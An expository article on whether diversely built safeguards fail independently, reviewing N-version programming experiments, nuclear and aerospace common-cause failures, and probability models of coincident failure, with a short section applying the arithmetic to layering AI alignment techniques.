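# Do differently built safeguards fail independently? Evidence from software diversity and nuclear common-cause failure, and its bearing on combining AI alignment techniques

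## Why engineers use redundancy and what independence means

Redundancy means using more than one component for the same job, so that a system keeps working when one of them fails. Aircraft carry several flight computers, and nuclear reactors have more than one way to shut down. Engineers often build the redundant parts differently, a practice called diversity, because copies of one design share its flaws. How much safety this adds depends on whether the parts fail independently. If they do, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, which can be very small. Otherwise the true probability can be far larger, and testing each part on its own won't reveal it. Software engineers and nuclear risk analysts have worked on this problem since the 1970s. AI developers now face a version of it, because many of them plan to make their systems safe by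 combining several imperfect methods.

### Faults, failures and demands

A fault is a defect in a program or component, such as a wrong line of code. A failure is the wrong behaviour that the fault causes on a particular occasion. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error in the system's internal state. They note that many errors never cause a failure.

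A demand is one occasion on which a system must respond correctly. A reactor protection system needs to act only when the plant gets into trouble, so a demand on it is the whole sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that its sensors record as conditions worsen. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, treat each such sequence as a single point in a huge space of possible demands. A program handles most of these points correctly and fails on the rest.

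The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a system responds wrongly to a demand drawn from those it meets in use. A pfd of 0.001, or 10⁻³, means one wrong response per thousand demands on average. A program will usually do the same thing every time it meets the same demand, but we can still speak of its probability of failure because nobody knows whether the next demand will be one it gets wrong. The pfd therefore depends on the setting as well as the program, so the same code can have a different pfd in a plant that makes different demands.

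Small pfds are hard to demonstrate. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target pfd of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 test demands without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in the pfd requires ten times as many. If engineers could achieve a small pfd by combining systems with larger ones, they would avoid much of this testing.

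### Backups and voting

The simplest way to combine systems is parallel redundancy. For example, two channels monitor the same reactor and either one can trigger a shutdown, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same demand. Suppose each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. If the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails, the pair fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This multiplication rule gives pⁿ for n channels that each have pfd p.

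Parallel redundancy suits a job where one response, such as shutting down, is always the safe one. It doesn't suit a computer that steers an aircraft, where two conflicting outputs give no clue as to which is right. There an engineer can run three computers and take the majority output. This arrangement, two-out-of-three voting, goes wrong when at least two of the three fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the pair, and all three fail with probability p³. The sum is

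3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, about 34 times lower than for one computer but three times higher than for the parallel pair. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) derived the equivalent formula for the probability of working correctly and credited the idea of triple redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann.

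Voting helps only when each component's probability of failure, p, is below 0.5. At p = 0.5 it changes nothing, and above that it makes failure more likely because the majority is usually wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk give the example of a computer that must run without repair for as long as its mean time to failure. Under their assumptions, it has about a 37% chance of lasting that long. Tripling the whole machine lowers the chance to about 31%, but splitting it into 60 modules and tripling each one raises the chance to 95%, because each module is far more reliable than the whole machine.

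The calculation requires a voter that never fails and modules that fail independently. Lyons and Vanderkulk later relax the assumption about the voter, but they assume independence throughout.

### Why identical copies are not enough

Independence is often a fair approximation for parts that wear out. Two valves of the same make corrode at different rates, so one may stick this year while the other lasts another ten years. But a flood could disable both at once. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables two or more components close enough in time to matter.

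A design fault is different because every copy has it from the start. If the copies also receive the same demands, they all fail whenever one does. A pair of identical programs, each with pfd p, then fails with probability p, so adding the second copy does not make failure less likely.

The first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, failed on 4 June 1996 because a backup unit had the same software fault as the main one. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and motion. They had identical hardware and software, and one stood by in case the other failed (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the board of inquiry's report). The software converted a number from one format to another without checking that it would fit. On this flight it did not fit, which raised an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any error.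 Both units stopped at almost the same moment, though neither had a physical fault, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. Lions attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which switching to a backup makes sense. The software was still running a sensor-alignment routine that, according to the European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996), had no purpose after lift-off.

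Identical copies of a program sometimes survive a software fault. Some faults cause a failure only when the machine is in an unusual internal state, and two loosely connected copies may not be in that state at the same time. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, in which paired copies of the same software tolerated 82% of software failures. But this protection disappears when both copies are in the same state and receive the same demand.

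In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program, usually from one specification and without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system takes the majority output. A mistake by one team should then appear in only one version, and the others can outvote it. Project managers can rely on the differences that arise when teams work apart, which is called natural diversity, or require different programming languages and methods, which is called forced diversity. Littlewood and colleagues trace the idea to Charles Babbage, who recommended using two computers when the word still meant people who did calculations.

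Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it believed that diversity would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

### Three things "independent" can mean

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, identifies two assumptions behind N-version programming. The first is that teams working separately will produce different faults, which makes coincident failures (failures of two or more versions on the same demand) less likely. The second, "much stronger" assumption is that the versions will fail independently, so the multiplication rule applies. People can easily mistake the first assumption for the second because they use "independent" to mean at least three things.

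Independence can mean separate development, in which teams have no contact and so cannot copy each other's mistakes. It can also mean a difference in design, as when two programs use different algorithms, or when a reactor can stop the nuclear reaction either with solid rods or with boron dissolved in water. Only the third meaning, failure independence, is about probability. It means that the failure of one system does not change the probability that the other fails, and the multiplication rule requires it. Littlewood and colleagues describe the usual informal reasoning as a chain in which different ways of working lead to different products, and different products lead to different failures. Both steps are plausible, but neither is guaranteed.

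Suppose two teams that have never met write calendar programs, one in Ada and the other in C, and both forget that 2100 is not a leap year. Their code looks nothing alike, yet both programs will give the wrong date on the day after 28 February 2100. Conversely, two valves of the same make, from one designer and one factory, may still come close to failing independently. So how a system was made, or how different its parts look, is at best indirect evidence of how the parts will fail. In 1986, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence directly and found that separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

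### What the multiplication rule leaves out

Let A be the event that one system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and B the event that a second system fails on that same demand. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two systems' failures overlap, compared with what chance alone would produce. Each system scores 1 on every demand where it fails and 0 on the rest. The covariance is the average product of the two scores minus the product of their averages, with all averages weighted by how often each demand occurs. The average scores are the two pfds, so the identity is this definition rearranged, and it holds for any pair of systems. The systems fail independently when the covariance is zero.

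If two programs each fail on 100 of 10,000 equally likely demands, each has a pfd of 0.01. These figures don't determine how many of the failures coincide.

| Demands on which both programs fail | Probability that both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | +0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | +0.0099 |

With ten shared demands, a parallel pair fails ten times as often as the multiplication rule predicts, but only a tenth as often as either program alone. The second program may therefore well be worth having, even though the failures are not independent.

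Shared failures matter more as the individual systems improve, so multiplying pfds is least accurate for the very reliable systems where safety engineers most want to use it. Suppose two systems have 1% of their failures in common. If each has a pfd of 10⁻³, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the product of their pfds. If each has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times the product.

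A parallel pair can never do worse than its better member, whatever the covariance, but majority voting among three versions can do worse than a single version. If every demand that defeats one version also defeats exactly one of the other two, the trio fails on one and a half times as many demands as a single version does.

Negative covariance has been observed in an experiment. Bishop describes a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a simple reactor protection program. The researchers could switch individual faults on and off, which let them measure how often each pair of faults caused failures together. The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only produce a 1 where the right answer was 0, and the other's could only do the reverse,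 so no demand could make both wrong at once. Such a pair is safer than one whose failures are independent, but someone has to find the mechanism before relying on it. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

### Stacking alignment techniques

The same arithmetic applies to alignment techniques, the methods meant to make an AI system's behaviour or goals match what its developers intend. No known technique is reliable enough alone, so developers plan to use several at once. They call this defence in depth, an older safety engineering term for using several protections so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, and *International AI Safety Report 2026*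 (2026) calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cites aerospace and nuclear power as models, and describes layers that would all have to fail before a safety incident could occur. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit depends on independence, using the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 and are each sufficient for safety when they work. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰, which is far better than a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at 0.1, and the single technique is ten times safer than all ten together. Real techniques presumably fall somewhere in between, but even a little correlation can make the risk much higher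 than 10⁻¹⁰. For example, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a circumstance that defeats all ten techniques, the risk is at least ten million times larger.

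## The Knight–Leveson experiment and later tests with human programmers

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, but nobody had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. Researchers in two earlier experiments had counted two versions as correct whenever they agreed, which would hide any mistake the versions shared. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, designed their experiment specifically to test independence. It is still the usual reference point, and *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes a repeat of it with AI coding agents.

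### How the experiment worked

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The task, a simple anti-missile system, came from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Another research group had already used the problem, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that had come up. An ambiguous specification can lead several programmers to make the same mistake.

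All the students wrote in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult textbooks and mathematicians, as programmers at separate companies might. They also received a ready-made function for comparing real numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

Each student had fifteen sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. The program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version and hidden some of the overlap in failures they wanted to measure. A test of this length reliably catches only fairly frequent failures, since a program that fails on 1% of cases still has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing.

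Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases. For each case, a program produces the launch decision and 240 intermediate results, all yes-or-no values. They compared all 241 values with the output of a reference program, which had already been through several million test cases in the earlier project. Any difference or crash counted as a failure. They estimated that the million cases correspond to about twenty years of use, since each one stands for an unusual event and most radar scans show nothing new.

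### Ten times too many coincident failures

The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases.

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent versions would sometimes fail together too, so the question is how often. Write p₁, p₂, … p₂₇ for the versions' failure probabilities. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is

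P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

because each term swaps one version's success for its failure. Whatever remains, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail. The published failure counts give P₀ ≈ 0.981165 and P₁ ≈ 0.018708, which leaves about 0.000127. Independence therefore predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million cases, a tenth of the actual number. The gap is much wider for larger groups. Independence predicts less than one case in the million on which three or more versions fail, and there were 704.

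To check whether this was bad luck, Knight and Leveson calculated how many standard deviations the count lay from the prediction. If the versions were independent, the number of coincident failures would vary around 127 with a standard deviation of about 11.3. The observed 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction (z = 100.51), and any z above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The size of z mostly reflects the size of the experiment. With a million cases, even twice the predicted number of coincident failures would have given a z of about 11. The tenfold excess is therefore a better measure of how strong the dependence was.

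The dependence also varied widely between pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 test cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together in the million tests. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 predicted under independence. Similar teaching at one university does not explain the pattern, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined at this stage involved programs from both universities.

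### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. The faults that occurred in only one program were often ordinary slips. One student typed the wrong index in a function call, which caused 1,297 failures. Another left out the statement that sets a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures.

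The shared faults were more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, and small angles that differ noticeably can have nearly equal cosines. For instance, the cosines of 0.5° and 1° differ by about 0.0001. More than one student also made a mistake in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if the points are in line, but these students forgot one of the possibilities.

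Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same cases. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. The amount of overlap depends on how the rest of each program uses the faulty calculation.

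Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for why people working separately would make the same mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Alternatively, programmers may make many unrelated slips, but compilers and tests remove most of those and leave the shared misunderstandings. If so, ordinary debugging improves each version but increases the share of its remaining faults that other versions also have.

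Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in more detail and found, more surprisingly, that seemingly different mistakes in different parts of the programs could also cause correlated failures. They concluded that some inputs make several parts of the solution difficult at once, so one programmer may make a mistake at one step and another at a different step, and both programs fail on the same input. Looking for identical faults would miss this dependence. They also thought that minor changes to how the teams work would do little to prevent it. A probability model describes the effect with a "difficulty function", which gives each input its own chance of making a randomly chosen version fail.

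### The dispute with the advocates of N-version programming

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for this problem. They wrote that they did not know whether the result extended to other programs. They also wrote that the result meant an N-version system might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that N-version programming doesn't work. A designer could still reach the required reliability with more versions, as long as the calculation allowed for coincident failures. But they advised engineers to wait for more evidence before using the method in crucial systems.

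Avižienis, who had co-invented the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after publishing their first results.

Joseph dismissed the experiment as a classroom assignment. Avižienis and Lyu pointed out that their own programmers had worked in pairs, on full-time salaries, for twelve weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, and that they could not see why pay or the time of year would stop people from making similar mistakes. They thought professionals' mistakes might even be more alike, because students' errors are probably more random. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that program's failures correlated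 with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. This single case does not show how a group of professionals would have done.

Avižienis and Lyu also criticized the size of the task. They contrasted its six-page specification with the 64 pages of a flight-control experiment they had run at UCLA, and argued that a small problem leaves little room for versions to differ. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs averaged 554 lines and the UCLA Pascal version had 1,288, so both were tiny beside a medium-sized program of 50,000 lines or more. They added that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the versions more alike. This is a good answer to the objection about diversity, but the programs' small size still limits how far the results apply. Knight and Leveson had already conceded in their 1986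 paper that the results apply only to small pieces of a larger system, though they argued that these are the pieces an engineer would most likely duplicate.

Avižienis went further and denied that the students had done N-version programming, which he said required rules for communication, isolation and testing that the experiment lacked. He and Lyu conjectured that the proper process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avižienis's own published descriptions and kept the programmers just as isolated. Their versions also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. The 200-case acceptance test only screened programs for the experiment, and the students had done their own testing before it. More testing might not have helped much, since Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found in a separate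 study of eight programs that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

The critics also believed their own experiments had given different results. The UCLA flight-control teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Later tests exposed five more faults, two of which were identical. Knight and Leveson objected that these figures count faults, whereas independence is about failures, and nobody at UCLA had tested whether the failures were independent. The objection is sound, because the cosine fault shows that the number of shared failures can't be reliably judged from the number of shared faults. They also noticed that identical faults were a much larger proportion of the faults found late, as one would expect if testing mainly removes unrelated faults.

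Joseph questioned whether it counts as a failure when two of three versions are wrong in different ways, since the voter then finds no majority and issues no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it should has failed. Who is right depends on the application. The A310's slat and flap control disconnects when its two programs disagree, and the crew can land safely without it, so a detected disagreement there is far better than an undetected error. A computer that has to keep steering cannot disconnect. When the output is a single yes or no, two wrong versions always give the same answer, so they outvote the correct one.

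None of these criticisms overturns the finding that the 27 programs did not fail independently, but they limit how confidently anyone can extend it to large systems built by professionals.

### How much voting still helped

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same million cases to calculate the average failure rate across all possible groups of three versions with two-out-of-three voting. A single version failed on about 700 cases on average, and a group of three on about 37. Voting therefore made failure 19 times less likely, even though the versions' failures were dependent. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one case in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single version.

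Assuming independence therefore overstated the benefit by a factor of more than thirty, but the benefit over an average version was still large. Six of the programs never failed, so any one of them alone would have done at least as well as any trio. But nobody could have identified those six beforehand, because all 27 programs had passed their acceptance tests.

### The NASA experiment and its repeat

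Critics and defenders soon worked together on a larger study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which included both Knight and Kelly. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program. The program must estimate a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four faces of a half-octahedron, and identify which sensors have failed.

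*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes the procedure of the NASA experiment. Graduate students wrote the programs in Pascal over ten weeks in 1985. Each program went through 75 acceptance cases and 1,196 certification cases, a much stricter filter than Knight and Leveson's, before it was run on 920,746 cases meant to represent use. Seven of the twenty versions passed all of these. Some of the others failed on the same case, in groups of two to eight, and the NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson emphasized this result in their reply because the development method closely resembled the one at UCLA.

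The gain from voting varied widely with conditions. Littlewood and colleagues grouped the averages by how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the test.

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the test | Single version's pfd | Voting trio's pfd | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.000472 | 0.00014 | 3 |
| 1 | No | 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2 |
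| 1 | Yes | 0.006387 | 0.0001 | 64 |
| 2 | No | 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.028928 | 0.0024 | 12 |

A designer who knew only the overall average would have a poor idea of what voting achieves in any one of these situations.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to the programmers' misconceptions. The program compares readings from each pair of faces, and a bad sensor on one face should put all three comparisons involving that face out of tolerance. Five teams, at three universities, mishandled cases where four comparisons were out of tolerance at once, mostly because they assumed this would never happen. All five versions failed together on 47 inputs, and four of them failed together on another 133.

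Walker and Caglayan also confirmed that different mistakes can produce coincident failures. They list 14 pairs of versions whose correlated failures came from related misconceptions, and 17 pairs whose failures coincided even though the errors were conceptually unrelated. In another case, two teams made the same mistake, leaving the same result unset after a system failure. This caused 2,197 failures in one version and 41,528 in the other, but the two versions never failed on the same input. Walker and Caglayan concluded that spreading the work over several universities was not enough to reduce coincident failures much.

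In 2002, 34 student teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same application again, this time in C and from a corrected specification. Cai and colleagues ran the programs on 100,000 random cases, and only four versions ever failed. Two pairs failed together, one on 25 cases and the other on 32, and no three versions failed on the same case. If the four versions failed independently, their failure rates would predict about 63 coincident failures in total, which is close to the 57 observed. The match is poor for individual pairs, since the pair with 25 coincident failures should have had 8, and another pair that should have had 17 had none. With so few faulty versions, the close match in the total may well be luck.

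Cai and colleagues estimate that three versions were between 900 and 20,000 times more reliable than one, which is too high for majority voting. In part of their calculation, they divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, but each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios and can outvote the third version in all of them. Counting every affected trio gives a gain of about 460. That is still far more than in the earlier experiments, and the cleaner specification is one likely reason.

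### Thousands of programs from an online judge

Each of these experiments covers only one problem and at most a few dozen programs. Meine van der Meulen got round this limitation by using the Online Judge, a website run by Miguel Revilla of the University of Valladolid. The site publishes programming problems, lets anyone submit solutions and marks them automatically. By May 2004 it had received over 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems. The programmers came from all over the world and were 22 years old on average.

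In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) chose problems with at least a thousand submissions and only one correct output for each input. He used only each author's first submission, because an author's later attempts tend to repeat its faults. He left out programs that got everything wrong and ran the rest on a fixed set of inputs, usually 2,500 or 10,000 per problem. The journal article, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* by van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), covers 36,123 programs for one problem and 89,402 for sixty problems.

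In one problem, the program is given two numbers and must search the range between them. Of 13,575 programmers, 8,069 got it wrong at first, in about a thousand distinguishable ways. But 3,585 of the programs failed to allow for the first number being larger than the second.

Van der Meulen calculated the average pfd of a parallel pair, then repeatedly removed the least reliable programs from the pool and recalculated it to see how the benefit of a second version changed with quality. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable programs, a second version made failure about a hundred times less likely on average. If two programs with a pfd of 0.0001 failed independently, the second would make failure ten thousand times less likely. The shortfall from independence therefore grew as the programs became more reliable.

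He also compared pairs written in the same language with pairs that mixed C, C++ and Pascal, and the mixed pairs did slightly better. C and C++ programmers made many mistakes in the headers of counting loops that Pascal programmers almost never made, but most other faults were much the same in all three languages.

These results are more general than the earlier ones because the samples are larger, but the conditions were less controlled. Most of the programs are no longer than a single routine in a commercial system. Nobody supervised the programmers, and some of them used two accounts, though the copies that van der Meulen found were mostly of correct programs. First submissions also contain more faults than software that has been through normal debugging, so he relied on the trimmed pools to study reliable programs.

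### Several versions or one good one?

*N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) argues for spending a project's budget on several versions rather than one, especially where failure is expensive. The argument does not require the versions to fail independently. Hatton judged that voting among several ordinary versions improves reliability more than developing a single version by the best available methods, and he expected this advantage to increase as the required reliability rises.

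Littlewood and colleagues accept that diverse versions are more reliable on average but dispute the extrapolation, which holds only if the gain from voting grows as the individual versions improve. To imitate a better development process, they deleted the least reliable versions from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time. The gain fell from 19 to 7 after four deletions, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. This broadly supports Hatton, although the figure of 92 depends on only four coincident failures. In the NASA data, by contrast, voting helped most under the conditions where single versions were least reliable, and reduced failures by a factor of only two to five where they were most reliable. In a simulation by Djambazov and Popov (1995), dependence also increased as programs improved.

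Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. The NASA data compare the same programs under easier and harder conditions, rather than better and worse programs. The Online Judge results come closer to testing Hatton's argument. Pairing two independent programs that each have a pfd of 0.1 can give only a tenfold gain, so the hundredfold gain for reliable programs means that the benefit grew with quality, on average and for small programs. Littlewood and colleagues' objection still stands for a particular project, because the developers cannot tell in advance how dependent their versions will be.

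Researchers also disagree about whether N-version programming is worth its cost. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues, against Hatton, that the gain in reliability is real but too small to justify the expense, compared with other ways of tolerating faults. It cites a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who assumed a limited development budget and found that one reliable version is almost always the better investment. Sha and Hatton differ largely over how much extra effort improves a single program, which the experiments with many versions were not designed to measure. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one university study, Shimeall and Leveson's, that had compared N-version programming with other uses of the same money.

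## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Programmers who work separately can still have trouble with the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) turned this observation into a probability model a year before Knight and Leveson published their results. In the model, programs written in complete isolation fail together more often, on average, than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict, unless every input is equally hard.

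### The Eckhardt–Lee model

The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might produce from one specification, each with some probability of being the one delivered. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on demand x. If θ(x) = 0.1, about one team in ten would deliver a program that fails on x. The value of θ(x) does not depend on why the programs fail. Two programmers may make unrelated mistakes that both cause a failure on x, which is how the model accounts for the coincident failures that Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced to different faults.

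The next demand is random too. E[θ] is the average of θ over all demands, weighted by how often each one occurs. It equals the average pfd of the programs that teams might write.

Now suppose that two teams work separately. The model represents this by two independent draws, which is as strict a form of separate development as anyone could ask for. On any particular demand x the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on the next demand is the average of this over all demands:

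P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step uses the definition of variance. The multiplication rule gives (E[θ])², so it underestimates the average pair's joint pfd by the variance of θ. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for all demands that occur in use.

For example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that every program handles the rest correctly. The average pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the multiplication rule predicts that two programs fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. But both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 1% of demands are hard, so the joint pfd is 10⁻⁴. This is a hundred times the prediction, though still a tenth of a single program's pfd.

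Two programs can fail independently on each demand but not across all demands, because one program's failure is evidence about the demand. Before a demand arrives, the second program has a 0.001 chance of failing on it. If the first program fails, the demand must be a hard one, and the second program's chance of failing rises to 0.1. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

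The dependence comes from how much difficulty varies between inputs, not from its average level. The average pfd is 0.001 throughout the table.

| Share of demands that are hard | θ on the hard demands | Joint pfd of two programs | Ratio to the independent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |

If every team gets the hard demands wrong (θ = 1), a second program adds nothing. Programs fail independently only if all demands are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. A program that has passed its tests usually handles nearly all demands correctly and fails on a few awkward ones, so difficulty varies greatly between demands.

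### When extra versions stop helping

The same approach works for majority voting. The system's pfd is the probability that most of the versions fail on a demand, averaged over all demands, where each version fails on demand x with probability θ(x). In the 1% example, a three-version system fails on a hard demand with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028. Its pfd is therefore 0.00028, compared with about 0.000003 if the versions failed independently.

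Eckhardt and Lee also tried a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable. In it, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, θ never exceeds 0.1, and the average pfd is 0.0002. Voting among five versions makes failure about a hundred times less likely, but if the versions failed independently, it would make failure more than a hundred thousand times less likely. Reaching a pfd below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions, rather than the five needed under independence. These figures are only illustrations, since Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in real programs.

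The 0.5 threshold for voting now applies to θ on each demand, so adding versions helps where θ is below 0.5 and hurts where it is above. As the number of versions grows, the system's pfd approaches the share of demands with θ above 0.5, plus half the share with θ exactly 0.5. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions are better than any other number. In another, 60% of programs fail on a small set of inputs and all programs handle everything else, so voting does worse than a single version even though the average pfd is tiny. If reliable versions failed independently, voting would always help. This example shows that it can hurt when they don't, though Eckhardt and Lee thought such a case highly unlikely.

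### The Littlewood–Miller model

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them use different methods, such as different languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, both programs fail on demand x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over demands gives

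P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. If the methods are identical, the covariance equals Var(θ), which is the Eckhardt–Lee result.

Suppose, in the 1% example, that method B also has θ = 0.1 on 1% of demands, but a different 1%. Each program still has an average pfd of 0.001. But on every demand at least one program is certain to be right, so the joint pfd is zero and the covariance is −10⁻⁶. Two programs that both contain faults can therefore, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

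The benefit shrinks quickly if the hard demands overlap. If half of A's hard demands are also hard for B, the joint pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times the independent value. The failures are independent only if exactly 1% of A's hard demands are hard for B, which is the overlap that chance alone would produce. Using different methods does not make that overlap likely.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods in data from two experiments. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for an experiment on seeding programs with errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one". The calculation needed 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, more than any real project would have.

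The same inputs can be hard to program for even when the methods differ, just as the Ada and C calendar programs both mishandled the year 2100. This problem also affects functional diversity, which is the use of different physical principles, measurements or functions to achieve one safety goal. For example, one reactor protection channel might measure pressure while the other measures temperature. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini argue in *Design Diversity* (2001) that even functional diversity does not justify assuming independence. Different sensors make it less likely that one physical fault will disable both channels, but an unusual plant condition may be hard to program for whether the program reads pressures or temperatures.

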